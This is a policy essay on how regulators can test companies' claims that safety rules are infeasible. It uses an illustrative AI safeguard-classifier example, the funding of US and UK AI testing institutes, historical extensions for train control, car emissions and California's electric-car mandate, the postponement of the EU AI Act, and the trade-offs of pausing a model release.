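Suppose a rule requires a classifier to block at least 95 percent of a specified set of 1,000 dangerous prompts, refuse less than 0.5 percent of harmless requests, and add less than 5 percent to the computing power needed to run the model. A developer claims that nobody can meet all three limits at once, and submits results for three designs. The numbers here are illustrative.

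| Design | Dangerous prompts stopped | Harmless requests refused | Extra computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large classifier on every request | 97% | 0.4% | 18% |
| Small classifier, lenient setting | 88% | 0.4% | 3% |
| Small classifier, strict setting | 95.5% | 1.6% | 3% |

Each design breaks one limit, so the claim looks well supported. But the developer never tried using the two classifiers in sequence, as Anthropic does. Suppose that at a still stricter setting, the small classifier flags 98 percent of the dangerous prompts and 5 percent of harmless requests. The large classifier then reads only the flagged requests, and the system refuses only those that both classifiers flag. An evaluator can calculate the extra computing power before anyone builds this:

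3 + (0.05 × 18) = 3.9 percent.

The small classifier misses 2 percent of the dangerous prompts and the large one misses 3 percent, so the system stops at least 95 percent even if they miss entirely different prompts. It also refuses no more than 0.4 percent of harmless requests, because the large classifier on its own would refuse every harmless request that the system refuses. If a test confirms these figures, the claim is false, even though everything the developer reported about its three designs was true.

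The same mistake would distort the forecast cost. Suppose the developer has revenue of $10 billion a year and spends $4 billion on running its models, or one cent per request. The large classifier alone would cost $720 million a year, or 7.2 percent of revenue. Running the two classifiers in sequence would cost $156 million a year, or 39 cents per thousand requests, which is 1.6 percent of revenue.

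Other results would support the developer. Suppose 40 of its engineers had spent nine months trying the sequence and a dozen other designs, and the best version within the other two limits stopped 91 percent of the prompts. If a government institute with full access reached 92 percent, and the best rival product 90 percent, that would be strong evidence that nobody could yet meet the rule. It would not show that nobody could meet it by the deadline, so the developer would still have to justify its timetable.

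A third possibility is that the threshold is wrong. If the best designs could stop 95 percent with 7 percent extra computing power, the regulator could loosen the computing limit and keep the same protection. If several developers already stopped 99 percent with 1 percent extra computing power, it could tighten the rule.

The test set might also be faulty. Suppose reviewers find that 60 of the 1,000 "dangerous" prompts are ordinary chemistry homework. A perfect classifier would let those prompts through, so it would score 94 percent and break the rule. Once the regulator removes them, a classifier that stops 900 of the remaining 940 scores 95.7 percent and meets the rule.

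The limit on refusals deserves scrutiny too. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a classifier that just met the limits would stop 95 of the 100 dangerous requests in every million and refuse about 5,000 harmless ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the 95 could cause, which no test of the classifier can measure.

### Who can check the evidence

A government institute is the obvious candidate to review this evidence, because it can see confidential material and doesn't sell AI. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the think tank CSIS, reports that CAISI, the US testing centre, has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. But access to a finished model doesn't necessarily include the designs the developer abandoned or the costs it recorded, which are the most important evidence for an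 infeasibility claim.

CAISI also has little money. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, put CAISI's budget at about $15 million in the 2026 fiscal year and estimated that it needs at least $84 million a year. The $15 million consists of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. At IFP's assumed cost of about $350,000 a year per technical employee, including overheads, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for additional computing power.

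The $84 million would cover much more than checking developers' claims, including monitoring foreign AI and representing the United States in international standards bodies. IFP allots $24.6 million to developing tests and standards and $13.7 million to running tests and monitoring the field, not counting support staff and computing. It also estimated that a minimal version of the centre would cost $26 million.

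IFP is campaigning for a larger budget, but other estimates are similar. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that an enlarged centre would need $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set it up. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to give CAISI $20 million a year, said the real need was closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, planned to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year.

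By November 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its annual allocation was still $10 million. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Outsiders can learn little from the centre's checks if it does not publish them. Two former officials told the AP that the government had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. Supporters of that arrangement hope it will bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that the centre will soften its findings to suit the industry.

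Britain has considerably more capacity. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to publicly funded computing power. It also tests leading models before release, but it depends on agreements with developers because it has no legal right to access.

Illinois has approved a law requiring outside evaluations, but legislators in California and New York removed similar duties from their bills before passing them, according to CSIS. Independent auditors can check whether a developer reported all its test runs and followed its own procedures. To judge whether a better classifier is possible, they would also need engineers and enough computing power to try building one. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason not to try very hard. Groups such as FAR.AI and Gray Swan can attack public models without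 the developer's permission, but they cannot see what a safeguard costs.

Rivals and suppliers have the engineers to assess a developer's claim, but some of them would gain from a strict rule. Rivals may also find it convenient to agree that none of them can comply, as the Justice Department suspected carmakers of doing in 1969. A regulator should therefore question them separately and ask each for test results. It could also appoint a mixed panel of experts, as the French judge did in the Yahoo case, and publish any dissent.

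### The voluntary framework of June 2026

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a framework for testing advanced models before release. Developers could choose to give the government up to 30 days' early access, but the government gained no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the tests concern models' hacking abilities.

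Officials finished the White House framework for testing AI models by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

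There are good reasons to keep some test questions secret, especially if they describe how to attack real systems. The reasons for keeping the thresholds secret are weaker, because an attacker would learn much less from them. The 30 days are probably enough to test a finished model but less likely to be enough to try several new safeguards, although Anthropic trained a classifier against one jailbreak in less than three weeks.

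### What the public can check

Public companies in the United States have to disclose major risks, and investors can sue those that mislead them. If a developer tells a regulator that a rule would ruin it but tells investors that it expects no significant effect, it should have to explain the difference. The explanation may be innocent, since a cost that would end one product can be trivial for a large company. A warning to investors is weaker evidence than a reassurance, because lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of.

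Compliance in another country or state is often better evidence, as with Anthropic's watermark. For example, a developer that hires an outside evaluator to comply with the Illinois law could hardly tell California that doing so is impossible. But an outsider should check that the product is the same in both places, and that the company is complying and hasn't just signed something.

Rivals' products are useful for checking claims about performance. Anyone can compare published jailbreak and refusal rates, or run a public test on several models. These comparisons don't show whether a rival loses money on its safeguard or has a model that is cheaper to protect.

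A firm's own promises can also be useful evidence. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls on companies that train and deploy the most advanced models to have internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. If a signatory later called outside audits infeasible, a regulator could reasonably ask what had changed.

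The accord's commitments are general, so it would be less help in a dispute about a particular threshold. It creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance. A promise is also evidence only of what a firm was willing to say it could do, and the firm may have been too optimistic.

### Trade secrets and small developers

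Developers will object that a record of failed designs would help their competitors. The regulator can keep the designs confidential and publish only the test results, the effort spent and the approximate cost. Several AI laws already let developers remove sensitive details from the safety policies they publish. But confidentiality requires the public to trust whoever saw the full record, which is harder to justify if the examiner has stopped publishing or its staff may soon work for a competitor.

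Producing all this evidence could also overwhelm a small company. Many small developers would not have to, because American laws on advanced AI generally apply only above high thresholds for computing power, spending or revenue. Those that are covered could use a supplier's classifier and submit the supplier's test results, or share the cost of testing with similar firms.

This does not help a small developer with an unusual model that no supplier's classifier fits. If testing costs $500,000, that is 0.005 percent of annual revenue for a company with $10 billion and 10 percent for one with $5 million. But exempting every small firm would leave a gap, because a small developer can still release a dangerous model. The EU deals with this by letting officials apply its stricter rules to particular models below the usual size threshold.

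### Tests that firms learn to pass

A developer that knows a test can tune its safeguard to that test. It can also submit many versions until one passes by luck. Suppose a classifier stops 94 percent of dangerous prompts of a certain kind, and the rule requires it to stop 95 percent of a random sample of 1,000 of them. The classifier has about a 10 percent chance of passing. If the developer submits ten equally good versions, each tested on a new sample, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

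The regulator's best defence is to publish the threshold and method but keep the prompts secret, replace them regularly, and limit how often a developer may submit. It can also compare scores on secret and published prompts, since a large gap suggests that the developer has tuned its classifier to the published ones. This approach requires experts who can keep writing new prompts. Secret prompts may leak, and even new ones can miss an attack that nobody on the regulator's staff has thought of.

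### Who supplies the experts

Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute told Axios that less than 1 percent of people with doctorates in AI go into government. Most of the others who understand these systems work for companies that must follow the rules or that hope to do business with regulated companies. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued for safety standards led by industry and developed alongside government oversight. The companies have a point that industry practice changes quickly, but under such standards the firms that must comply would have a large say in what counts as feasible.

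The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has suggested recruiting experts for temporary "tours of duty". Britain's institute shows that a government can hire many technical staff. A regulator can ask experts to disclose their financial interests, and can pay critics to challenge the industry's figures. But someone on a two-year tour may hesitate to offend a future employer. The American centre has also had trouble keeping leaders. The government hired and fired one director within days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months.

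### Results that date within months

Costs can fall quickly, as they did for Anthropic's classifiers, so a developer's honest figures from January could be badly wrong by December. The developer should date each result, state which version of the model it tested, and repeat the main tests shortly before the rule takes effect.

Repeating a test is usually cheaper than designing one. IFP expects that a good set of tests could run for many years before it needs major changes. That seems optimistic for safeguard tests, because attackers keep inventing new techniques. An old test would still show whether costs had fallen, but it could make a classifier look safer than it was. The UK institute has warned that the most informative tests may be expensive, so a regulator with a small budget may be able to afford them for only a few models a year.

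## Deciding before the evidence is complete

A regulator can demand good tests, repeat them, and still not know whether firms will meet a rule in time. It must then keep or relax the rule, and either choice may be a mistake. How confident it needs to be depends on how bad each mistake would be.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Let p be the chance that firms can meet the rule in time, H the harm that the rule prevents if they can, and C the loss if the regulator keeps the rule and they cannot. C might include idle factories, products that nobody can buy, and money spent on designs that don't work. Compared with relaxing the rule, keeping it brings an average benefit of pH and an average loss of (1 − p)C. The regulator should therefore keep it if

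pH > (1 − p)C,

which is the same as

p > C ÷ (C + H).

Suppose H is $100 million and C is $300 million. The threshold is 300 ÷ 400, or 75 percent, so a regulator that puts the chance of success at 60 percent should relax the rule. Now suppose the regulator can review progress and relax the rule before firms have prepared their factories, so that a failure costs only $50 million. The threshold falls to 50 ÷ 150, or 33 percent, and the regulator should keep the rule even though its estimate is still 60 percent.

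In 1973, the D.C. Circuit made this kind of comparison without figures and decided that wrongly refusing carmakers a suspension would do more harm than wrongly granting one. A rough ratio of C to H is often enough. If C is a tenth of H, the threshold is 9 percent, and only very strong evidence of infeasibility would justify relaxing the rule.

The formula treats every dollar of loss the same, no matter who bears it. When a government postpones a safety rule for trains, passengers bear the risk while the railroads save money. A regulator may reasonably give more weight to losses borne by people who did not choose the risk and will not be compensated.

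H is also an average, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster gives the same H, $100 million, as a steady run of small accidents. Many people would pay more to avoid the disaster because nobody could undo it. The chance of a rare disaster is also the hardest number to estimate. If it is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, H rises to $1 billion, and with C at $300 million the threshold falls from 75 to 23 percent.

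Finally, the regulator's decision can change p, the chance of success, because firms work harder on a safeguard if they expect the rule to hold. If the promise of early relaxation led them to cut their research and p fell from 60 to 30 percent, the promise would defeat its purpose, because p would be below even the lower threshold of 33 percent.

### Train control and the conditional waiver

A waiver reduces C by excusing firms that cannot comply on time. To keep p from falling, a government can reserve waivers for firms that have made a serious effort. American railroads received extensions both with and without conditions for positive train control, a system that automatically stops a train before it hits another train, takes a curve too fast, enters a work zone or passes through a switch in the wrong position.

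Congress required positive train control in October 2008, a month after a commuter train hit a freight train in Los Angeles and killed 25 people. The commuter train's engineer had been texting. The deadline was the end of 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, a briefing for Congress, cites an estimate of about $14 billion to equip some 60,000 miles of track.

The main difficulty was making so much equipment work together. According to *Positive Train Control* (Fleming, 2018), testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, each railroad had to install more than 20 major components and make its system work with the trains of other railroads that used its track. One large freight company had 24 such tenants.

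In February 2013 a federal official could name only four railroads that were perhaps on schedule. In 2012 the Senate had passed a bill allowing one-year extensions for railroads that had made a good-faith effort but found full compliance infeasible. The final law left out these extensions. In August 2013 the GAO recommended that Congress let the regulator extend the deadline case by case, as Inside GNSS's *Positive Train Control Postponed* recounts, but Congress did not act until the deadline was close.

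By September 2015, 20 of the 29 railroads in GAO's *Positive Train Control* expected to miss the deadline by one to five years. The Senate Commerce Committee (2015) reported that several had told Congress they would or might suspend service, because operating illegally could expose them to lawsuits and insurance problems. Congress had left itself a choice between a possible shutdown and extending the deadline for every railroad.

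In October Congress gave all the railroads three more years, and up to two years beyond that to railroads that met six conditions. A railroad had to have installed all its hardware, acquired its radio frequencies, trained its staff and begun advanced testing in regular service. It also had to submit a new schedule and certify that it would comply by the end of that schedule. Inspectors can check most of these conditions more easily than they can judge good faith. The testing condition was weaker for smaller freight and commuter railroads, which could ask the regulator to accept substitutes, and 12 of them planned to rely on earlier stages of testing.

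In 2018, 32 of the 40 railroads expected to need the extra time. But the GAO pointed out that the regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, had no power to extend the deadline beyond 2020. On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was working on all 57,536 miles of route that required it.

Most railroads were right that they would miss the 2015 deadline, but they might have met it if they had started faster. The final extension worked, probably in part because it had measurable conditions and a fixed end date. By 2018 the railroads had also bought most of the equipment, so giving up would have made little sense.

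People died during the wait for positive train control. In *The State of Positive Train Control Implementation in the United States*, Robert Sumwalt (2018) counted 22 accidents since the 2008 law that the system could have prevented, with 29 deaths. Sumwalt chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such accidents. At least 15 of the deaths came before the original deadline, so the extensions did not cause them. At least five came afterwards, in a derailment in Washington State and a collision in South Carolina. During the collision, the signals were out of service for work that included preparing for positive train control, so installing the safeguard also carried some risk.

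### Interim standards, phased deadlines and reviews

When a full standard is delayed, an interim standard provides part of the benefit and gives firms practice with the new technology. The looser exhaust limits for 1975 cars did both, since carmakers fitted catalytic converters to most of their models while the full limits were delayed.

A phased deadline limits how much of a firm's output is at risk in any one year. A 2007 NHTSA rule required electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, on 55 percent of a carmaker's new light vehicles in the first year, 75 percent in the second and 95 percent in the third. From the 2012 model year, all new light vehicles had it. This was a fairly easy test of the method because more than a quarter of 2006 models already had the system, and carmakers had been planning to install it in most of the others.

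Scheduled reviews allow the early relaxation that lowers C in the formula, but their results may depend on who conducts them. In 2012 the EPA set greenhouse gas limits for cars and promised to review the limits for 2022 to 2025 models by April 2018. A technical study in 2016 found that carmakers could meet them at a cost similar to or lower than the original forecast, and the EPA confirmed them in January 2017. A new administration reopened the review, reached the opposite conclusion in April 2018 and loosened the limits in 2020. Automotive technology had not changed enough in those 15 months to explain the reversal. A regulator can make such a reversal harder for its successors by specifying in advance which test results or costs would justify a change.

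### California's electric cars

In 1990 California's Air Resources Board required zero-emission vehicles, which at the time meant battery-powered cars, to make up 2 percent of the largest carmakers' sales in the state from 1998, 5 percent from 2001 and 10 percent from 2003. The board planned to review the mandate every two years. In 1995 a panel of battery experts advised the board that advanced batteries would not be ready for mass production by 1998.

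In March 1996 the board withdrew the targets for 1998 to 2002 and kept the one for 2003. In return, carmakers agreed to put a limited number of electric cars on the road and to sell cleaner petrol cars nationally. The board later let them meet most of the 2003 target with hybrids and very clean petrol cars. After carmakers sued, the board rewrote the rule again to let them comply partly by building a small number of fuel cell cars. GM recalled its EV1 electric cars and crushed most of them.

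The board expanded the mandate again once better batteries were available. It expected its 2012 rules to raise zero-emission cars and plug-in hybrids to about 15 percent of new sales by 2025, and their share reached roughly 25 percent in 2023. A 2022 rule required all new cars to be zero-emission or plug-in hybrid by 2035. Congress revoked the federal permission for that rule in June 2025, and California sued.

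The carmakers were right about the 1998 targets. Lithium-ion batteries, which eventually made electric cars practical, only came on the market in 1991, and for years demand for phones and laptops did more to improve them than any car regulation. The board was right to withdraw the early targets, but its later concessions are harder to judge. They gave carmakers little reason to keep building electric cars while batteries were improving, and nobody can tell how much sooner such cars would have sold well if the targets had held.

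### How extensions reward delay

A firm that expects an extension has a reason to delay compliance. Suppose compliance costs $50 million, and missing the deadline costs $200 million if the government doesn't extend it. If the firm waits and the government extends the deadline, the firm spends nothing for the time being. When the chance of an extension is above 75 percent, the expected cost of waiting is less than 0.25 × $200 million = $50 million, so waiting is cheaper. If all the firms reason this way, they will all be late, and the government will find it hard to refuse an extension.

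A firm that complied on time has meanwhile spent its $50 million and may have a more expensive product to sell. A fee can reduce this unfairness. Since 1977 the Clean Air Act has allowed makers of heavy-duty engines to keep selling engines that miss a new standard by a limited amount, if they pay a penalty on each one. The penalty has to remove the competitive advantage of not complying, and it increases over time. This caps C because no firm has to close, while still giving firms a reason to meet the standard.

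The truck maker Navistar tested this arrangement. Its rivals met the 2010 limit on nitrogen oxides, 0.20 grams per horsepower-hour, by treating the exhaust with an injected fluid. Navistar tried to do without the fluid, and its engines emitted up to 0.50 grams. It stayed within the law by using credits it had earned under earlier limits. In January 2012, as the credits were running out, the EPA hurriedly set a penalty of up to $1,919 for each of the heaviest engines.

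Rivals sued, complaining that the penalty was too low. The D.C. Circuit struck it down in June because the EPA had not invited public comment, and in July Navistar announced that it would adopt the fluid system after all. A new rule in September raised the maximum penalty to $3,775, but the court later struck that down on procedural grounds too. Navistar did comply, but the threat of having no legal engine to sell may have influenced it more than the penalty did. The case also shows that a regulator should set such a penalty before any company needs to pay it, when it is less likely to look like a rescue.

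Tradable credits make firms that are slow to comply pay those that comply early. Under California's electric car mandate, a company that sold more electric cars than required could sell credits to other carmakers. Tesla earned about $68 million this way in the first quarter of 2013. Without that money, it would have reported a loss instead of its first quarterly profit.

Governments can also grant extensions firm by firm, for short periods, and only to applicants that show what they have spent and built. This works less well if firms depend on each other. In 2015 five railroads expected to have train control working on their own tracks by the deadline, but the GAO warned that other companies' unequipped trains could hold them back. A deadline also has little force if officials can easily postpone it. The law on alcohol detection in cars, for example, lets NHTSA extend its own deadline by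 up to three years.

### The postponement of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties, such as risk management and checks before sale, on systems it classes as high-risk. The duties for many of these systems would have applied from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published a law postponing them:

| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems that stand alone, such as software for screening job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
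| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two main reasons for postponing the Act's high-risk duties: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would oversee compliance. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. Without a standard, the company has to work out for itself what the Act's general wording requires, and may pay for work that later proves unnecessary.

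This was mostly a claim that firms did not know how to demonstrate compliance, not that they could not build the safeguards. The evidence for it is good. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By the time of the update, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. The EU's data protection authorities were worried about the postponement but accepted that some of the reasons for it were "at least partially objective", in an opinion available on dataprotection.ro, the Romanian authority's website.

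The European Commission first proposed linking the dates to the missing standards. The duties would have started six or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other tools were ready, and no later than the dates in the table (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). This would have matched the delay to its cause, but companies would not have known the date far in advance, and those whose experts help write the standards would have had a reason to work slowly. The data protection authorities also questioned whether a movable deadline gave enough legal certainty, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Member states and the European Parliament chose fixed dates.

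The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment, because it regarded the changes as technical. Legislators therefore had an estimate of what companies would save but not of the harm the duties would have prevented during the delay, so they could not have calculated even a rough threshold for p.

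That harm could last much longer than the postponement. The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, says in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) that a hiring system released before December 2027 might stay outside the Act indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, warned that companies now have an incentive to release their riskiest systems early, because those carry the most duties.

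A company that releases such a system in November 2027 and leaves it unchanged for six years avoids six years of duties because of a 16-month postponement. The exemption matters less for products that change often, but how much less will depend largely on whether authorities treat a new underlying model as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2030 in any case.

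The EDPB, the board of the EU's data protection authorities, asked legislators to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as those on transparency. That would have worked like an interim standard. Instead, every company got the same extension, whether it had prepared for August 2026 or done nothing. The EU could have set conditions like those for the railroads, requiring companies to keep records of risks and test results while they waited, although this would not have produced the missing standards.

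The law passed by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). Some critics thought it did too little for companies. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. If most of the standards are still missing in late 2027, the EU will face the same choice again, and companies will have one more reason to expect an extension.

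### Pausing a release

Instead of granting a waiver, a regulator can keep a new product off the market until the safeguard works. A carmaker that could not sell its 1975 models would have had almost nothing to sell, but an AI developer can keep offering its previous model. C is then roughly the extra value of the new model over the old one during the pause. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, it could keep selling its older models, and Fable 5 was back within three weeks.

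Suppose a new model is worth $100 million a month more than the old one to its developer and users, and the safeguard needs another three months. Pausing the release until then costs $300 million. If releasing the model without the safeguard carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $500 billion, the expected harm is $500 million and the pause is worthwhile. At 1 in 2,000, the expected harm is $250 million, which is less than the cost of the pause. Nobody can estimate such chances to within a factor of two, so a regulator has to decide how cautious to be. One argument for caution is that the developer would earn much of the revenue but could never pay for the disaster.

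A pause also gives the developer a stronger incentive to finish the safeguard than a waiver does. A paused developer loses money every week until the safeguard is finished, whereas one with a waiver earns money and may gain by reporting that it needs another year.

A pause keeps people from using the model, including those who would use it to find and repair security flaws. If the regulator has set an impossible standard, the pause amounts to a ban. Officials may also be slow to end a pause, because they are more likely to be blamed for a disaster than for delaying a useful product. A regulator can limit these problems by publishing the test that must be passed to end the pause and setting itself a deadline for judging the results.

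Competition between firms creates another difficulty. If only one developer has to pause, its customers may move to a rival with worse safeguards, which could increase the danger. The pause could also penalize a developer for looking hard for faults and reporting them. Applying the same test to every model of similar ability would largely solve these problems, although a small developer might find a three-month pause much harder to survive than a large one would.

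Competition between countries is harder to deal with. A government can keep an unsafe foreign model off its own market, as it can with cars, but it cannot stop developers abroad from catching up. How much this matters depends partly on facts that a regulator can investigate, such as how far behind the nearest foreign rival is. If the rival is nine months behind, a single three-month pause leaves most of the lead, while a pause for every new model might not. A pause in sales also doesn't have to stop research, so the developer could lose revenue without losing much of its technical lead. But the unreleased model would still be on the developer's computers, where a thief could copy it or the developer's staff could misuse it.

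Developers in each country can cite the other country as the reason not to pause, and both may be sincere. Governments could resolve this only by agreeing on common limits and finding a way to check that the other side follows them.

A more modest option is to release the model only to a small group of approved customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Those customers get some of the benefit, and the developer learns how the model behaves in real use while still working on the safeguard. This protects the public only if nobody else gains access, which the White House reportedly doubted in the case of Mythos.
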